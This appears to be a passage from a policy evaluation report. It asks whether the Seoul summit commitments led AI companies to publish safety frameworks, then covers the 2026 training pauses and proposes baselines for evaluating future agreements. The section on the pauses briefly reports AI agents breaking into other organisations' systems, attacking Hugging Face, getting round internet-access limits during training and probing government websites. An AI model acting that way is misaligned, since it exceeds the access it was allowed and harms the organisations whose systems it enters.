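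Companies also like to be seen keeping their promises, so they might mention Seoul even if they had planned to publish anyway. Microsoft's account is more believable than most because it distinguishes between causes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) repeats that the framework began with Seoul, but its list of changes refers to the EU code and new laws in New York and California.

Some of the work seems to have started before the Seoul summit. In May 2024 AWSInsider (2024) quoted Amazon as saying that the commitments were in many ways "the culmination of a multi-year effort". In October 2023 Microsoft described its safety practices for the British summit, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023). These included a board, run jointly with OpenAI, that reviewed frontier models before release. The Seoul summit may therefore have led Microsoft to write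 down and publish some practices it already had. The 2023 statement also complicates the baseline, because Microsoft wrote it for an earlier international summit and it may itself be a result of international cooperation.

Amazon thanks METR for its feedback on the framework. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its help made them easier to write. Seoul may still have had an effect, since Amazon may have wanted the help because of the deadline.

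#### Wording

Distinctive language copied from the commitments would be good evidence that they influenced the frameworks. Like the Seoul text, Amazon's framework is about "severe risks" and thresholds, and both Microsoft and Meta say they will stop development if they can't reduce a risk enough.

However, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that the commitments were inspired by existing frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Amazon could have borrowed the same ideas directly from Anthropic. A phrase more typical of the Seoul commitments is a better test. In AGORA's copy, companies must set thresholds at which risks "would be deemed intolerable". The word "intolerable" appears in neither xAI's draft nor Microsoft's 2026 framework.

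The frameworks' contents vary too much for the Seoul commitments to have determined them. METR found thresholds based on a model's capabilities in 9 of the 12 frameworks, and conditions for halting development in 8. Companies could have met the commitments with other kinds of threshold, but Cohere and Nvidia also wrote largely about ordinary business risks, which suggests that they had their customers in mind. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria, and the median score was about 18%. Many companies seem to have met the deadline with a fairly thin document.

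#### The companies that did not publish

Only 12 of the 20 signatories published, so the deadline was not enough on its own. The commitments probably worked only where a company had other reasons to comply, such as rivals that had already published or a regulator that would soon ask for the same thing.

Comparing early and late joiners reveals little about whether signing led companies to publish frameworks. Of the 13 original signatories that had no framework in May 2024, seven published one by March 2025, as did two of the four late joiners. The rates are similar (54% and 50%), but the late joiners probably faced the same deadline, and Magic seems to have published before it signed. Comparing signatories with outsiders is no better. All twelve companies on METR's list are signatories, but a company willing to publish a framework has little reason not to sign.

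#### Verdict

| Claim | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul produced the idea of safety frameworks | False | Nothing; three frameworks are older |
| Seoul explains why six companies published in the same eight days | Almost certain | Another deadline that week which nobody has noticed |
| Most of those six would not otherwise have published by March 2025 | Probable | Internal plans from before May 2024 with an earlier date |
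| Seoul shaped what the frameworks contain | Possible, but the evidence is weak | Early drafts with notes referring to the Seoul text |
| The frameworks made AI safer | Unknown | Records of releases that a framework delayed or changed |

A reasonable guess is that four to six of the 12 companies with a framework in March 2025 had one because of the Seoul summit, so six to eight of the 20 signatories would have had one without it. If the best possible result was for all 20 to have one, the Oslo-Potsdam score is between 0.33 and 0.43. That is respectable for a voluntary promise, but the score measures only whether companies published a framework.

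The effect may also have been temporary. Since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, so Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would probably have published by then in any case. Seoul brought their publication forward by about eleven months. The effect may have lasted longer for Cohere and G42, which are based in Canada and the United Arab Emirates.

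New laws have since become a bigger influence on the text. A version that xAI (2025) finished on 30 December, two days before the Californian law took effect, states that it complies with that law. It also replaces the "X%" with real numbers. In June 2026, xAI (2026) added terms from the EU code.

Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks its framework tracks, though it is still working out how to test for them. But it now promises to discuss improvements once a year instead of every six months, citing its legal obligations as the reason.

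Seoul may also have contributed to these laws, so they are not purely rival explanations. Stelling and colleagues point out that legislators increasingly build company frameworks into their reporting requirements. If twelve published examples made it easier for California to write its law, some of the law's effect should be credited to Seoul. To test this, an evaluator would need to know what the drafters were reading in early 2025, and whether they would have demanded frameworks if only three companies had one.

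### The training pauses of 2026

Stopping work on a new model can cost a company much more than publishing a framework. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, weeks after it realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later it said it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

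OpenAI paused again in September, but the exact trigger is less clear. The company cited an agent that had got round limits on its internet access during training, while some press reports linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites.

There is strong evidence that incidents caused the pauses. Each pause came soon after the company discovered or disclosed that its agents had done something unauthorised, and the companies gave safety reasons for stopping. Pausing is also expensive, which makes their explanation more credible than a press release about a new policy would be. But the companies may also have been concerned about investigators, lawsuits and customers after a public embarrassment.

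There is no comparable evidence for an international cause. The United States and China announced their incident channel only in late September, after both companies' summer pauses, and the Paris declaration came in November. The best candidate is Seoul, where companies promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. But the companies' known public explanations were about their own incidents and safeguards, not Seoul.

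In early July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a Future of Life Institute review panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near dangerous thresholds. Within two months, two of the four had paused anyway, so their written pledges were evidently a poor guide to what they would do after a serious incident.

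The Seoul summit might still have had an indirect effect if managers used their safety frameworks to decide when to stop. OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the most dangerous level. But OpenAI first published a framework five months before the summit, so the summit could at most have made the company take it more seriously.

The two companies may have influenced each other, since it is easier to stop when a rival has stopped too. If Anthropic paused partly because OpenAI had, or the other way round, that would be cooperation of a kind, though no government arranged it. To find out, an investigator would need to know when each company made its decision and when it learned of the other's. So far the public has mostly seen the dates of the announcements.

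### What to record now

Some baselines will soon be impossible to collect. Nobody has published how long American and Chinese officials currently take to learn of AI incidents that affect them. Once the incident channel opens, an evaluator will need that figure to tell whether warnings have become faster, and officials' memories will be a poor substitute for records. Each government could record when each incident it already knows about occurred and when its officials learned of it, even if it keeps the list secret for now.

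A baseline should cover several dates before the negotiations and include companies and countries that aren't expected to join. For the Seoul commitments, it would have been enough to send each developer a short survey in early 2024 asking whether it was writing a safety framework, how far it had got and when it planned to publish.

Companies and ministries could also keep a dated record of important decisions, such as whether to release, delay or pause a model. Each entry would list the options, the reasons, and any outside request or agreement that the decision-makers discussed. They should write it on the day of the decision, before anyone knows the outcome.

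Most companies would refuse to publish such a record, but they could deposit it with an auditor and agree to release it after five years. To show that nobody had rewritten it, they could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document that changes if anyone alters the text. Managers could still write a flattering version at the start, but they couldn't substitute a better reason later without being detected.

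*Predictions made in advance* would help estimate the counterfactual. In May 2024, forecasters could have estimated how many of the 13 signatories without a framework would publish one by the following March, with and without the Paris deadline. With the deadline in place, seven did. If the forecasters had predicted about seven with the deadline and three without it, an evaluator would now have a baseline of three that hindsight couldn't have influenced. If they had predicted twelve with the deadline, their estimate without it would deserve less trust.

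Supporters and critics of an agreement should both make such predictions and say what result would change their minds. The registry of emergency plans that Mengesha proposes could hold these predictions. It would also show whether companies made their plans more cautious after an agreement.

Governments could make later evaluation easier by how they introduce an agreement. Suppose 20 developers volunteer for joint testing, but the institutes have enough staff to test only ten in the first six months. Drawing lots for the first ten would be fair and would create two groups that differ only by chance. With so few developers, the comparison could detect only a large effect. But the institutes have to choose who goes first anyway, and drawing lots would add almost no work.
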